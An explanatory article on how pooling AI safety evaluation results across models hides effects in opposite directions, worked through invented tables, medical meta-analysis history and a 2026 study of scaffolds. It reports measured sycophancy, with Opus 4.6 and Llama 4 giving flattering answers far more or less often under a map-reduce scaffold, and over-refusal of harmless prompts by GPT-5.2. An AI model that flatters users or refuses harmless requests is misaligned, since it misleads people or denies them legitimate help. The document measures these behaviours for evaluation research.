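# When pooling AI safety results across models and conditions hides effects in opposite directions

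## What pooling does and how opposite effects cancel

Pooling means combining results from several groups into a single number. Researchers who test AI models for safety often do this. They give several language models the same prompts, repeat the test with something changed, and report one figure for the change's effect on safety. If the change made some models safer and others less safe, that figure can be near zero, and readers may conclude that the change did nothing. Most of the relevant statistical work comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades combining clinical trials and debating how to do it. Almost the same arithmetic applies to AI models, with each model taking the place of a trial or hospital.

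### One model under two conditions

In a safety evaluation, an evaluator gives prompts to a model, and a grader (a person or another model) marks each response safe or unsafe. The results can be summarized as a table of counts. The safe rate is the share of scored responses marked safe. A condition is a way of running the evaluation, such as with a certain system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), in a certain language, or through a scaffold, which is software around the model that splits, repeats or checks its work before returning an answer.

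Take an invented model with 200 scored responses in each of two conditions.

| Condition | Safe | Unsafe | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| System prompt | 180 | 20 | 90% |

The risk difference is the safe rate with the system prompt minus the rate without it, here 90% − 80%, or +10 percentage points (pp). The odds ratio is the odds of a safe response with the prompt divided by the odds without it. The odds are 180 to 20, or 9, with the prompt and 160 to 40, or 4, without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. People often mistake the odds ratio for the ratio of the two rates, which is only 1.125 here (90% divided by 80%).

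Before averaging odds ratios, statisticians take their natural logarithms. Cochrane, the network that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, explains this with odds ratios of 0.5 and 2, effects of equal strength in opposite directions. Their plain average is 1.25, which looks like a benefit. Their logs are –0.69 and 0.69, which average to 0, the log of an odds ratio of 1. In the table above, the log odds ratio is 0.81.

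A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh sample of the same size. For a simple average it is the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, the formula in NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards agency about statistics for AI evaluation. With safe-or-unsafe results the standard deviation is √(p(1 – p)), where p is the safe rate, so the standard errors are 2.8 pp for the 80% and 2.1 pp for the 90%. Squaring, adding and taking the root gives 3.5 pp for the difference between them. For the log odds ratio the standard error is the root of the summed reciprocals of the four counts:

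$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{180}+\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{160}+\tfrac{1}{40}} \approx 0.29$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions. Here the interval is 3.1 to 16.9 percentage points for the risk difference. For the odds ratio, it is calculated on the log scale and converted back, giving 1.26 to 4.01.

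These intervals depend on whether the evaluator wants to measure a model's performance on the exact questions in a benchmark or on the wider universe of similar questions. NIST separates the two, but evaluators often don't state which they mean. The √n formula suits the wider universe and gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed set. The formulas for comparing conditions also treat the two sets of responses as independent. An evaluator who gives the model the same prompts in both conditions has matched pairs, and should use a calculation that accounts for the matching.

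### Three operations with one name

The word "pooling" has more than one meaning, as Altman and Deeks (2002) pointed out in *Meta-analysis, Simpson's paradox, and the number needed to treat* while trying to clarify a dispute over trials of ways to help people quit smoking. One side used it to mean combining the effects found in separate trials, and the other to mean adding up the numbers from all the trials as if they came from one big trial. In AI evaluation, it can also mean averaging across different tests.

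The simplest way to pool results is to add up the raw counts. The analyst totals the safe responses across all models in each condition, divides by the total number of responses, and compares the two rates. Altman and Deeks call this "treat-as-one-trial". *Performance of several types of beta-binomial models in comparison to standard approaches* calls it the collapsed table, and notes that it assumes the same underlying risk in every study, which is rarely true of real studies. For safety evaluations, this would mean assuming that all models start from the same safe rate.

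Averaging within-model effects keeps the models apart until the last step. The analyst computes an effect for each model, $d_i$, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\bar d = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In an analysis stratified by model, the analyst first compares the two conditions within each model, or stratum, and then takes a weighted average of the results. A common weight is one over the squared standard error, which makes precise estimates count for more. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard tool for tables of counts, follows the same two steps with different weights.

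Averaging scores from different benchmarks is a different kind of operation. A "safety score" might average a model's scores for refusing dangerous requests, for truthfulness and for bias. These components measure different things, so they are not noisy estimates of a single underlying effect. Mazziotta and Pareto (2022), writing about social and economic indices, call an aggregation compensatory if a high value on one component can make up for a low value on another. They give life expectancy and national income as a pair for which one might not accept this. Averaging refusal and truthfulness scores is also compensatory, whether or not anyone intended it to be.

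The weights in such an average can also depend on arbitrary choices about how to divide the benchmarks. Three benchmark scores of 90, 60 and 60 average to 70. Splitting the first benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty gives scores of 90, 90, 60 and 60, which average to 75, even though the model's answers are the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a statistical model to average benchmark scores, acknowledges the same weakness in its own method, where an arbitrary split in effect doubles the benchmark's weight.

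### Cancellation

Now take two invented models, A and B, with 200 responses each per condition.

| Model | Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (120 of 200) | 75% (150 of 200) | +15 pp | 2.0 |
| B | 75% (150 of 200) | 60% (120 of 200) | –15 pp | 0.5 |
| Counts added up | 67.5% (270 of 400) | 67.5% (270 of 400) | 0 pp | 1.0 |

Averaging the two effects gives the same answer as adding up the counts. The risk differences average to zero, and so do the log odds ratios. Both calculations are correct, but neither model in the table has an effect of zero. With model B, unsafe responses rise from 50 in 200 to 80 in 200.

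Sampling noise does not explain the opposite effects in this example. The 95% interval runs from about +6 to +24 pp for model A and from about –24 to –6 pp for model B, while the interval for the average is –6.4 to +6.4 pp. More data would, if anything, make the misreading worse. With ten times as many responses and the same safe rates, the interval for the average shrinks to about –2 to +2 pp. That is strong evidence that the average effect is close to zero, but it looks like strong evidence that the change is harmless.

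Effects can cancel without this symmetry. Four models that each gain 5 pp and one that loses 20 pp also average to zero, and that pattern may be harder to spot because most of the models improved. A nonzero average can also mislead. If model A has 600 responses per condition and model B still has 200, precision weighting gives A three times the weight of B, and the average becomes +7.5 pp even though neither model's behavior has changed.

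### Simpson's paradox

Adding up counts has a separate problem that can appear even when all the models agree. Here are two more invented models, C and D, this time with uneven numbers of responses.

| Model | Before | After | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% (360 of 400) | 95% (95 of 100) | +5 pp |
| D | 40% (40 of 100) | 50% (200 of 400) | +10 pp |
| Counts added up | 80% (400 of 500) | 59% (295 of 500) | –21 pp |

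Both models became safer, but the totals show a large fall in safety because the mix of responses changed. Model C, which is safe most of the time anyway, supplies 80% of the "before" responses and only 20% of the "after" ones, so comparing the totals mostly means comparing model C with model D. Uneven numbers like these could arise innocently, for example if an evaluator discards responses that the grader could not score, or adds extra runs for one model late in the study.

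Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) traces it to Pearson in 1899 and Yule in 1903. It requires an overlooked variable that is unevenly allocated. In the table, that variable is the model that produced the response.

The warning that matters most for safety work came from drug regulation. *Pooling, meta-analysis, and the evaluation of drug safety* (Lièvre, Cucherat and Leizorovicz, 2002) described how companies applying to market a drug usually summarised its side effects by adding up the adverse events across all trials for each treatment and dividing by the number of patients. Real applications are confidential, so the paper used a hypothetical one, with four smaller trials against placebo in high-risk patients and two larger trials against an existing drug in low-risk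 patients. In the added-up totals, the adverse event occurred in 45 of 3,460 patients on the new drug and 19 of 1,460 on placebo. Both rates are 1.30%, which gives a relative risk (one rate divided by the other) of 1.00. Combining the trials' own relative risks instead gave 1.78, with an interval of 1.02 to 3.12, so adding up had hidden a harm. In the comparison with the existing drug, adding up exaggerated the harm, giving a relative risk of 5.20 when the second method gave 2.20.

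Every trial in that example had arms of equal size. The distortion came from 2,000 low-risk patients who took the new drug in trials with no placebo arm, which lowered the drug's pooled event rate. In the placebo-controlled trials alone, 34 of 1,460 patients on the new drug had the event, or 2.3%. An AI evaluation can repeat this error if its pooled results include a model that was tested in only one of the conditions.

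One real case is a much-debated analysis of 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which Rücker and Schumacher (2008) re-examined in *Simpson's paradox visualized*. Combining the results trial by trial gave an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.43, with an interval of 1.03 to 1.98. Adding up the raw counts across trials gave 0.94, which made the drug look slightly protective. Many trials had far more patients on rosiglitazone than on the comparison treatment, and many of these were short and recorded few heart attacks. The harm was less certain than 1.43 suggests, since a re-analysis with other stratified methods gave odds ratios between 1.26 and 1.36, most of them not statistically significant. But all the stratified estimates pointed towards harm.

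Adding up the counts from different trials rarely reverses an effect in medicine. Rücker and Schumacher checked 157 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of other studies) and found that it changed the sign of the effect in nine, none of them close to significance. Defenders of the method had made a similar point in the smoking dispute, arguing that it usually gives about the right answer and that the trouble comes from combining unlike trials. Altman and Deeks replied that an invalid method can still give the right answer, as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 does. They cited two nicotine-gum trials, each with a 6-point gain in quitting, for which adding up the counts gave a gain of 3 points. Across all 51 gum trials, it gave 8.1 points instead of 6.1. Cates (2002), in *Simpson's paradox and calculation of number needed to treat from meta-analysis*, had already shown a set of nursing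 trials in which the benefit appeared to reverse when the counts were added up.

Altman and Deeks write that the risk grows with the imbalance between groups, the spread in baseline rates and the disagreement between effects. Safety evaluators can at least control the imbalance, because they can usually run every model equally often in every condition.

### Why stratifying cures one problem and leaves the other

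A little algebra separates the two problems. For model $i$, let $p_i$ be the safe rate before the change and $q_i$ the safe rate after it. Let $b_i$ be the model's share of all the "before" responses and $a_i$ its share of all the "after" responses. The difference between the added-up rates is then

$$\sum_i a_i q_i - \sum_i b_i p_i = \sum_i a_i (q_i - p_i) + \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\, p_i$$

On the right, the sum containing $(q_i - p_i)$ is a weighted average of the models' own effects. The sum containing $(a_i - b_i)$ reflects only the shift in the mix of models. For C and D, the effects contribute +9 pp and the mix contributes –30 pp, which gives the –21 pp in the table. Stratifying compares each model only with itself, so the mix term disappears. With equal weights, the stratified effect for C and D is +7.5 pp.

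For A and B, the mix term was zero because each model supplied half the responses in both conditions. The pooled effect was zero because it averaged +15 and –15, and a stratified analysis averages the same two numbers. Different weights would give another result between –15 and +15, but it still wouldn't describe either model. The difference between the models is visible only in their separate effects, before averaging.

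Pooling can also change an odds ratio when every model has the same number of responses in each condition, so stratifying is worthwhile even then. Suppose one model goes from 10% to 50% safe and another from 50% to 90%. Each has an odds ratio of 9, but the pooled rate goes from 30% to 70%, an odds ratio of 5.4. The risk difference is 40 percentage points for each model and for the pooled data.

Stratifying does not remove differences in effect between strata. Statisticians call such a difference a quantitative interaction if the effect varies in size but not direction, and a qualitative interaction if its direction varies, as it does for A and B.

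A quantitative interaction can appear under one measure and not another. A model that goes from 50% to 60% safe and one that goes from 80% to 90% have the same risk difference but odds ratios of 1.5 and 2.25. The direction of an effect is the same under both measures, since a positive risk difference always goes with an odds ratio above 1. Noise can still make the estimated effects differ in direction when the true effects do not, and statisticians have separate tests for that.

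Both definitions follow EMEA's *Statistical principles for clinical trials* (2006), the European medicines regulator's text of an international guideline, which covers trials run at several hospitals. Where true effects differ between hospitals, it calls the interpretation of the overall effect "controversial" and recommends vigorous attempts to explain the difference. It treats a marked qualitative interaction as more serious. If nobody can explain the interaction, the effect may stay unpredictable until someone runs further trials.

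## A study of six models in which the average hid the disagreement

Real models have shown the same pattern as the invented models A and B. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a 2026 paper revised that October, David Gringras tested whether scaffolds change language models' scores on standard safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, a scaffold changed the pooled safe rate of five models by only 0.4 percentage points, although one model's rate fell by 16.8 points and another's rose by 18.8.

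### How the study worked

Gringras gave the same prompts to six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model ran under four conditions. In the direct condition, the model answered each prompt in a single call. The other three conditions each put a different scaffold around the model.

The ReAct scaffold lets a model reason, use a tool and read the result, repeating these steps up to five times. The tools were simple (a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt). The models used one in only about a quarter of the logged runs, so much of the time this condition was a direct call with extra instructions.

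In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a critic (a second copy of the model with different instructions) checks the draft for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may then revise it once.

In the map-reduce scaffold, one call to the model splits the prompt into sub-questions. Further calls to the same model, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without seeing the rest. A final call, the reducer, writes the response using the workers' answers and the original prompt.

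The prompts came from four benchmarks, each with its own idea of what a safe response is.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | Choosing the true answer to a factual question |
| BBQ | 800 | Choosing the correct answer about people in a short text, or "unknown" if the text leaves it open |
| Sycophancy | 500 | Choosing an answer that resists the user's apparent opinion |
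| XSTest/OR-Bench | 500 | Answering 375 harmless prompts and refusing 125 harmful ones |

The benchmarks are proxies that cover truthfulness, social bias, flattery and over-caution. Gringras did not test more dangerous properties such as deception or help with weapons. Software scored the first three benchmarks by extracting the letter of the chosen answer. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged each XSTest/OR-Bench response.

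Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The study departed from the plan in some ways, including using a simpler regression and adding Mistral Large 2 late. Of 62,808 responses, 60,112 remained after exclusions. Most of the excluded responses were Gemini's 2,000 sycophancy answers, because the provider had served the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead, so the sycophancy results cover five models and the other benchmarks cover six.

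The paper has one author, who built most of the testing pipeline with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Small choices about prompt wording or answer extraction could have favored Opus without anyone noticing. The paper tested the model versions available in February 2026, so the direction of any one model's result may not hold for its successors.

### The main regression

The main analysis was a logistic regression, which models the log odds of a safe response as a sum of terms:

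$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{scaffold}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{benchmark}}$$

The $\gamma$ and $\delta$ terms account for differences in safety between models and in difficulty between benchmarks. The $\beta_{\text{scaffold}}$ term is zero for direct calls, and for each scaffold it is the log odds ratio relative to direct calls. Every model answered the same prompts in every condition, so Gringras clustered the standard errors by prompt.

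For map-reduce, the odds ratio was 0.64 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.68). The raw safe rate fell from 75.9% to 68.6%, a risk difference of –7.3 pp (–8.1 to –6.4), or about one additional unsafe response for every 14 prompts. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the safe rate by 0.8 pp, which is within the margin Gringras had set in advance for calling two conditions equivalent.

The equation has only one $\beta$ per scaffold. Models can have different baseline safe rates, but the regression assumes that a scaffold multiplies the odds of a safe response by the same factor for every model on every benchmark. Statisticians call this a common-effect assumption. If it is false, the regression still produces an odds ratio with a narrow interval, and readers can't detect the problem from that output.

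The effect of map-reduce differed across the six models. Over all the benchmarks, it lowered the safe rate by 15.5 pp for Opus, 15.1 for DeepSeek, 6.9 for GPT-5.2 and 6.1 for Mistral, but raised it slightly for Llama and Gemini (0.9 and 0.8 pp, with Gemini on three benchmarks only). The preregistered test added terms that let each scaffold's effect vary by model, and Gringras rejected the hypothesis that all of those terms were zero (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). Leaving out Opus shrank the overall map-reduce effect from –7.3 to –5.6 pp, but the effect still varied by model.

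### The five-model table

The disagreement is greatest on sycophancy. In these prompts, a user gives some personal background, such as a profession or political leaning, and asks for an opinion. The safe rate is the share of responses that avoid telling the user what they seem to want to hear. Each cell has 500 prompts, except for GPT-5.2, which has 487 in the direct condition and 483 under map-reduce. The counts in brackets are calculated from the published percentages.

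| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% (207 of 487) | 45.8% (221 of 483) | +3.3 pp |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% (245 of 500) | 32.2% (161 of 500) | –16.8 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% (173 of 500) | 30.4% (152 of 500) | –4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% (161 of 500) | 33.4% (167 of 500) | +1.2 pp |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% (55 of 500) | 29.8% (149 of 500) | +18.8 pp |
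| Pooled | 33.8% (841 of 2,487) | 34.2% (850 of 2,483) | +0.4 pp |

Under map-reduce, Opus and DeepSeek together gave 105 fewer safe responses than before, and the other three gave 114 more. Pooling them leaves a net increase of nine safe responses out of almost 2,500. Each model's share of the responses is practically the same in both conditions, so this is not a case of Simpson's paradox. The average change, ignoring direction, is 8.9 percentage points.

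Reading the pooled row as "no effect" would be wrong for at least two of the five models. Choosing a model by its direct score would be even more misleading, because Opus ranks first of the five when called directly but third under map-reduce.

Gringras tested the sycophancy results for a model-by-scaffold interaction and got a Wald χ² of 183.9 with 12 degrees of freedom. A Wald test measures how far a set of estimated coefficients lies from zero, relative to their standard errors. The 12 coefficients come from three scaffolds and four models, with a fifth model as the baseline (3 × 4). If each scaffold had the same effect on every model, the statistic would average about 12, and the probability of a value of at least 183.9 would be below 10⁻³².

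The test covers all three scaffolds together, not map-reduce alone. It also detects any difference between effects, including differences in size only, so establishing a qualitative interaction requires looking at the individual models. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval runs from about –23 to –11 pp for Opus and from about +14 to +24 pp for Llama. These were the two most striking results among dozens of combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and selecting them this way tends to exaggerate them somewhat, but both intervals are far from zero. The changes in the other three models could each be noise.

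The results for Opus call for extra caution because an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy prompts. Gringras acknowledges that this might help or hurt Opus compared with models from other companies. Finding out would require a replication with independently written prompts.

Even the mild ReAct scaffold showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It raised the pooled safe rate on sycophancy by 0.3 pp, but DeepSeek gained 6.8 pp while the other four models lost between 0.2 and 2.2 pp.

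In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the first version of the study, Gringras wrote that the two large effects "cancel in the mean" and concluded that the scaffold alone is not enough to predict which way a model's results will move. The corrected data in the later version also support this conclusion.

### A second average, over benchmarks

The overall map-reduce effect of –7.3 pp averages over benchmarks as well as models, and the benchmarks disagree too.

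| Benchmark | Safe rate, direct | Map-reduce effect |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | –19.3 pp |
| BBQ | 90.8% | –8.3 pp |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.4 pp |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | 74.5% | +8.4 pp |
| All four | 75.9% | –7.3 pp |

The –7.3 pp effect also depends partly on benchmark size. TruthfulQA and BBQ each supply nearly a third of the responses because they have more prompts. Weighting the four benchmarks equally would shrink the effect to –4.7 pp. Either weighting is defensible, but neither closely reflects how often people ask a deployed model factual questions or try to get dangerous help from it.

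The 8.4 pp rise on XSTest/OR-Bench is hard to interpret because the benchmark mixes harmless and harmful prompts. Three quarters of the prompts are harmless ones that a model should answer, so a model can raise its score by refusing less. GPT-5.2 refused 57.1% of the harmless prompts when called directly and 37.1% under map-reduce, which is an improvement. But Llama's refusals of harmful prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, and reading the overall rise as "safer" overlooks that decline.

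Missing responses inflate that figure too. When Gringras compares only prompts that have a scored response from the same model in both conditions, the gain drops to 6.7 pp. The other 1.7 pp comes from a change in the mix of scored responses, which also distorted the totals for models C and D.

The multi-agent scaffold's small overall effect (–0.8 pp) similarly combines a loss of 7.6 pp on BBQ with gains of 4.1 pp on TruthfulQA and 2.1 pp on sycophancy.

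Gringras also divided the variation in the 60,112 outcomes by source. The choice of benchmark accounts for 15.1% of it and the choice of scaffold for 0.5%. The 0.5% reflects only each scaffold's average effect, in which effects in opposite directions cancel, so it doesn't show that scaffolds hardly matter. For example, DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 pp between its best and worst scaffolds.

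### Can one composite score rank the models?

A developer might average a model's results over all the benchmarks and conditions and call the result its safety score. The generalizability coefficient, G, is meant to indicate whether the same models would come out on top if the developer had picked other benchmarks and scaffolds. It comes from educational measurement, where researchers normally measure people and treat differences between raters as a source of error, as Anand (2026) explains in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. In AI evaluation, the models take the place of the people.

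The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* defines it as the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the relative error. A model's true score is the average it would get over all the benchmarks and scaffolds the evaluator might have chosen. Relative error is whatever changes the models' ranking when the evaluator chooses different ones. A benchmark adds relative error if it suits some models better than others, but not if it is equally hard for all of them. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies the same definition to ranking models by their average over six benchmarks, and counts interactions with benchmark as error.

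With four conditions and four benchmarks, the formula is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_m + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ms}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{mb}}{4} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{msb}}{16}}$$

where $\sigma^2_m$ is the variance of the models' true scores, $\sigma^2_{ms}$ and $\sigma^2_{mb}$ are the variances of the model-by-scaffold and model-by-benchmark interactions, and $\sigma^2_{msb}$ is what remains. The divisors are there because averaging over more conditions or benchmarks reduces the error.

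Gringras estimated G at 0.251 for the five models with complete data. The estimated variance of the true scores is about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. With a G of 0.251, the standard deviation of the error is about 4.5 percentage points. On these estimates, composite scores vary more because of which benchmarks and scaffolds happened to be included than because of true differences between the models. The model-by-benchmark interaction alone makes up 58.8% of the total random variance.

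But the 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, almost the whole scale. Gringras calculated it by bootstrapping, which meant drawing five models at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and recalculating G, 10,000 times. Five models are very few for estimating how much models in general differ. Anand had the same problem with about 40 systems, where the uncertainty in this variance was still larger than the estimate itself. Anand therefore mainly reported the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can detect, which does not depend on the variance.

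So the data do not show that a composite safety score is worthless, because the interval for its reliability includes both zero and 0.8, the conventional threshold that Anand uses. The estimate also varies considerably with the analysis. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises it to 0.58, and a different fitting method that includes Gemini gives 0.37. Gringras projects that even a much larger design, with eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, would reach only 0.51.

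Gringras concludes that the interval does not support basing deployment decisions on a single composite. That seems right, though the number of models is as much the reason as these particular benchmarks. It would be hard for almost any study of five models to show that its composite was reliable. A developer who wants to rely on a composite would have to show that it is reliable, probably by testing many more models. G also concerns how models rank, so a low value would not by itself show that a scaffold's effects cancel.

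### Where the answer options went

Much of the map-reduce loss occurs because models tend to leave out the answer choices when they split a multiple-choice question into sub-questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice.

Gringras logged the calls inside 150 map-reduce runs on three models. Recognizable answer options appeared in 75 of the prompts sent to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts that reached workers. Some of those 423 came from questions that never had options, but even so, few options got through. The reducer received the original question with its options, along with worker answers that had mostly been produced without them.

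To find out how much this mattered, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and told the workers to consider them. Five models then answered 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions again. The table gives the number of safe responses out of 200.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
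| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Adding up the rows gives a recovery of 60%, which is close to the individual figures for DeepSeek and Mistral but far from those for Opus and Llama. The individual figures are also imprecise (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%). The new prompts told the workers to consider the options as well, so the recovery may not come entirely from the options themselves.

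Two other checks suggest that the splitting, rather than the extra calls or reasoning, lowered scores. In a separate experiment, three workers each received the whole question and a fourth call combined their answers. On multiple-choice questions, this gave 772 correct or safe responses out of 1,100, the same number as direct calls. Gringras also asked models to reason at length without splitting the question. Their accuracy changed by between –0.4 and +5.5 pp, while map-reduce lowered the same models' accuracy by 5.5 to 30 pp on the same questions.

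A model can have the same knowledge and inclination to be truthful in both conditions and still score worse in one because the pipeline gave its workers a vaguer question. The benchmark records an unsafe response whether the cause is the model or the pipeline. A fall in the safe rate is therefore evidence about the model and scaffold together, and further experiments are needed to tell whether the model's underlying tendency to behave safely contributed to it.

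The answer format can change scores even without a scaffold. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the 70 sycophancy questions, the safe rate was 33.7% in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. The gap ranged from 2.9 pp for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 pp for Opus. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since another model judged the open-ended answers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect on questions about hazardous knowledge. Two small open models almost never refused in multiple-choice form, even on questions they mostly refused in open-ended form.

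It is unclear how much of this applies to the five-model table. Gringras restored the options only for TruthfulQA and BBQ, so nobody has measured how far lost options explain Opus's fall or Llama's rise on sycophancy. A garbled question could, however, explain why the models range from 11.0% to 49.0% when called directly but only from 29.8% to 45.8% under map-reduce. If splitting the prompt made the answers more haphazard, the most resistant model would tend to fall and the least resistant to rise, even if neither model's tendency toward sycophancy had changed. GPT-5.2 doesn't quite fit this pattern, since it started high and rose slightly, but its change is small enough to be noise.

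The cause matters less to someone who deploys Opus inside this kind of scaffold. Whatever the model's disposition, users would get more sycophantic answers to prompts like these than they would from Opus directly.

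## The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio when models disagree

The Mantel–Haenszel method, like regression, can produce a single odds ratio from several models, and it is simple enough to do by hand. Mantel and Haenszel developed it at the US National Cancer Institute and described it in *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease* (1959). Retrospective studies compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. Haenszel had been working on such studies of smoking and lung cancer.

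The two groups in such a study often differ in other ways, such as age, and this can make a harmless exposure look dangerous. Researchers can correct for this by stratifying, for example by age group, and the Mantel–Haenszel method combines the strata into one estimate and one test. It uses odds ratios because researchers in a retrospective study decide how many sick people to include, so they can't measure risk directly. Someone testing AI models can measure both safe rates, so they don't have to use the odds ratio.

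### The estimator, step by step

Each model supplies four counts.

| Condition | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce | a | b |
| Direct | c | d |

Let n be the total of the four. The model's own odds ratio is ad/bc. To combine the models, the analyst calculates ad/n and bc/n for each one, adds up each column, and divides the first sum by the second:

$$\hat\psi = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / n_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / n_i}$$

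The invented models A and B have odds ratios of 2 and 0.5. For A, ad/n is 30 and bc/n is 15, and for B these values are reversed, so the combined odds ratio is (30 + 15)/(15 + 30) = 1. A zero in one of a model's cells is not a problem, because the calculation doesn't require a separate odds ratio for that model.

The same steps work for the five-model table of sycophancy results. The figures below are calculated from counts rebuilt from Gringras's published percentages, not taken directly from the paper. For Opus, ad/n is 161 × 255 / 1,000, or 41.1, and bc/n is 339 × 245 / 1,000, or 83.1.

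| Model | ad/n | bc/n | Odds ratio | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.8 | 55.9 | 1.14 | 20.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 41.1 | 83.1 | 0.49 | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 49.7 | 60.2 | 0.83 | 22.1% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 1.06 | 19.7% |
| Llama 4 | 66.3 | 19.3 | 3.43 | 7.1% |
| All five | 277.5 | 272.1 | 1.02 | 100% |

The combined odds ratio is 277.5/272.1, or 1.02. The usual formula, which assumes that all the models share one odds ratio, gives a 95% interval of 0.91 to 1.15. *Analysis of odds, probability, and hazard ratios* (2019) gives a standard error that doesn't need this assumption, but using it hardly changes the interval here.

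The accompanying test, usually known as the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, compares each model's safe responses under map-reduce with the number to expect if the condition made no difference. Opus gave 406 safe responses in total, and half of all its responses were under map-reduce, so the expected number is 203. The actual number was 161, a shortfall of 42. DeepSeek falls short by 10.5, while Llama exceeds its expected number by 47, GPT-5.2 by 7.9 and Mistral by 3. The test adds these up before squaring:

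$$\chi^2 = \frac{(7.9 - 42 - 10.5 + 3 + 47)^2}{270.9} \approx 0.11$$

The 270.9 is the variance of the sum if the condition has no effect in any model. The p-value is 0.74. Some software, such as the R package metafor, applies a continuity correction by default, which lowers the statistic to 0.09 and raises the p-value to 0.77.

A reader who saw only "odds ratio 1.02, p = 0.74" could not tell that the odds of a safe response had halved for Opus and more than tripled for Llama.

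### Where the weights come from

Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, show that the Mantel–Haenszel estimator is a weighted average of the strata's own odds ratios. The weight of each stratum is its bc/n. If p is a model's safe rate when called directly and q its safe rate under map-reduce, with $n_0$ and $n_1$ responses in the two conditions, the weight is

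$$w = \frac{n_1 n_0}{n}\; p\,(1-q)$$

The Mantel–Haenszel weights depend on how many responses the evaluator collected and how safe each model was, not on a judgment about how much each model matters. Llama gets only 7.1% of the weight, less than a quarter of Opus's share, because it rarely gave a safe answer when called directly.

The weights also depend on which condition comes first. Comparing direct calls with map-reduce, instead of the other way round, swaps the two columns, which raises Llama's share to 23.9% and lowers Opus's to 14.8%. The weights therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of importance. The combined odds ratio is still consistent, since it changes from 1.02 to its reciprocal, 0.98.

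Sample size matters more for the conclusion. If Gringras had used twice as many prompts for Llama and every model's safe rates had stayed the same, the combined odds ratio would have been 1.18 (p ≈ 0.003), and map-reduce would have looked protective. Doubling the prompts for Opus instead would have given a combined odds ratio of 0.90 (p ≈ 0.04), and map-reduce would have looked harmful.

Greenland raised essentially this objection in *Interpretation and estimation of summary ratios under heterogeneity* (1982). When odds ratios differ across strata, the quantity that the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio estimates varies with irrelevant features of the sampling design. Greenland suggested modifying the weights, or using a different family of estimators and keeping the Mantel–Haenszel summary for cases where a common odds ratio is reasonable.

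Textbooks often start from such cases. An online statistics course from Penn State introduces the method by assuming that the odds ratio is equal across all strata. Its worked example is a trial in which the treatment raised the success rate at all six sites. The combined odds ratio of 1.84 therefore has the right direction for every site, even though the sites' own odds ratios range from about 1.3 to 5.1. A combined odds ratio for the five models won't necessarily have the right direction for each model.

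### Two null hypotheses

A p-value of 0.74 is weak evidence against a null hypothesis, but people could have either of two null hypotheses in mind. The strong null is that the condition has no effect in any stratum, and the weak null is that the effects average to zero. The strong null implies the weak null, but not the reverse. Models A and B satisfy the weak null and violate the strong one.

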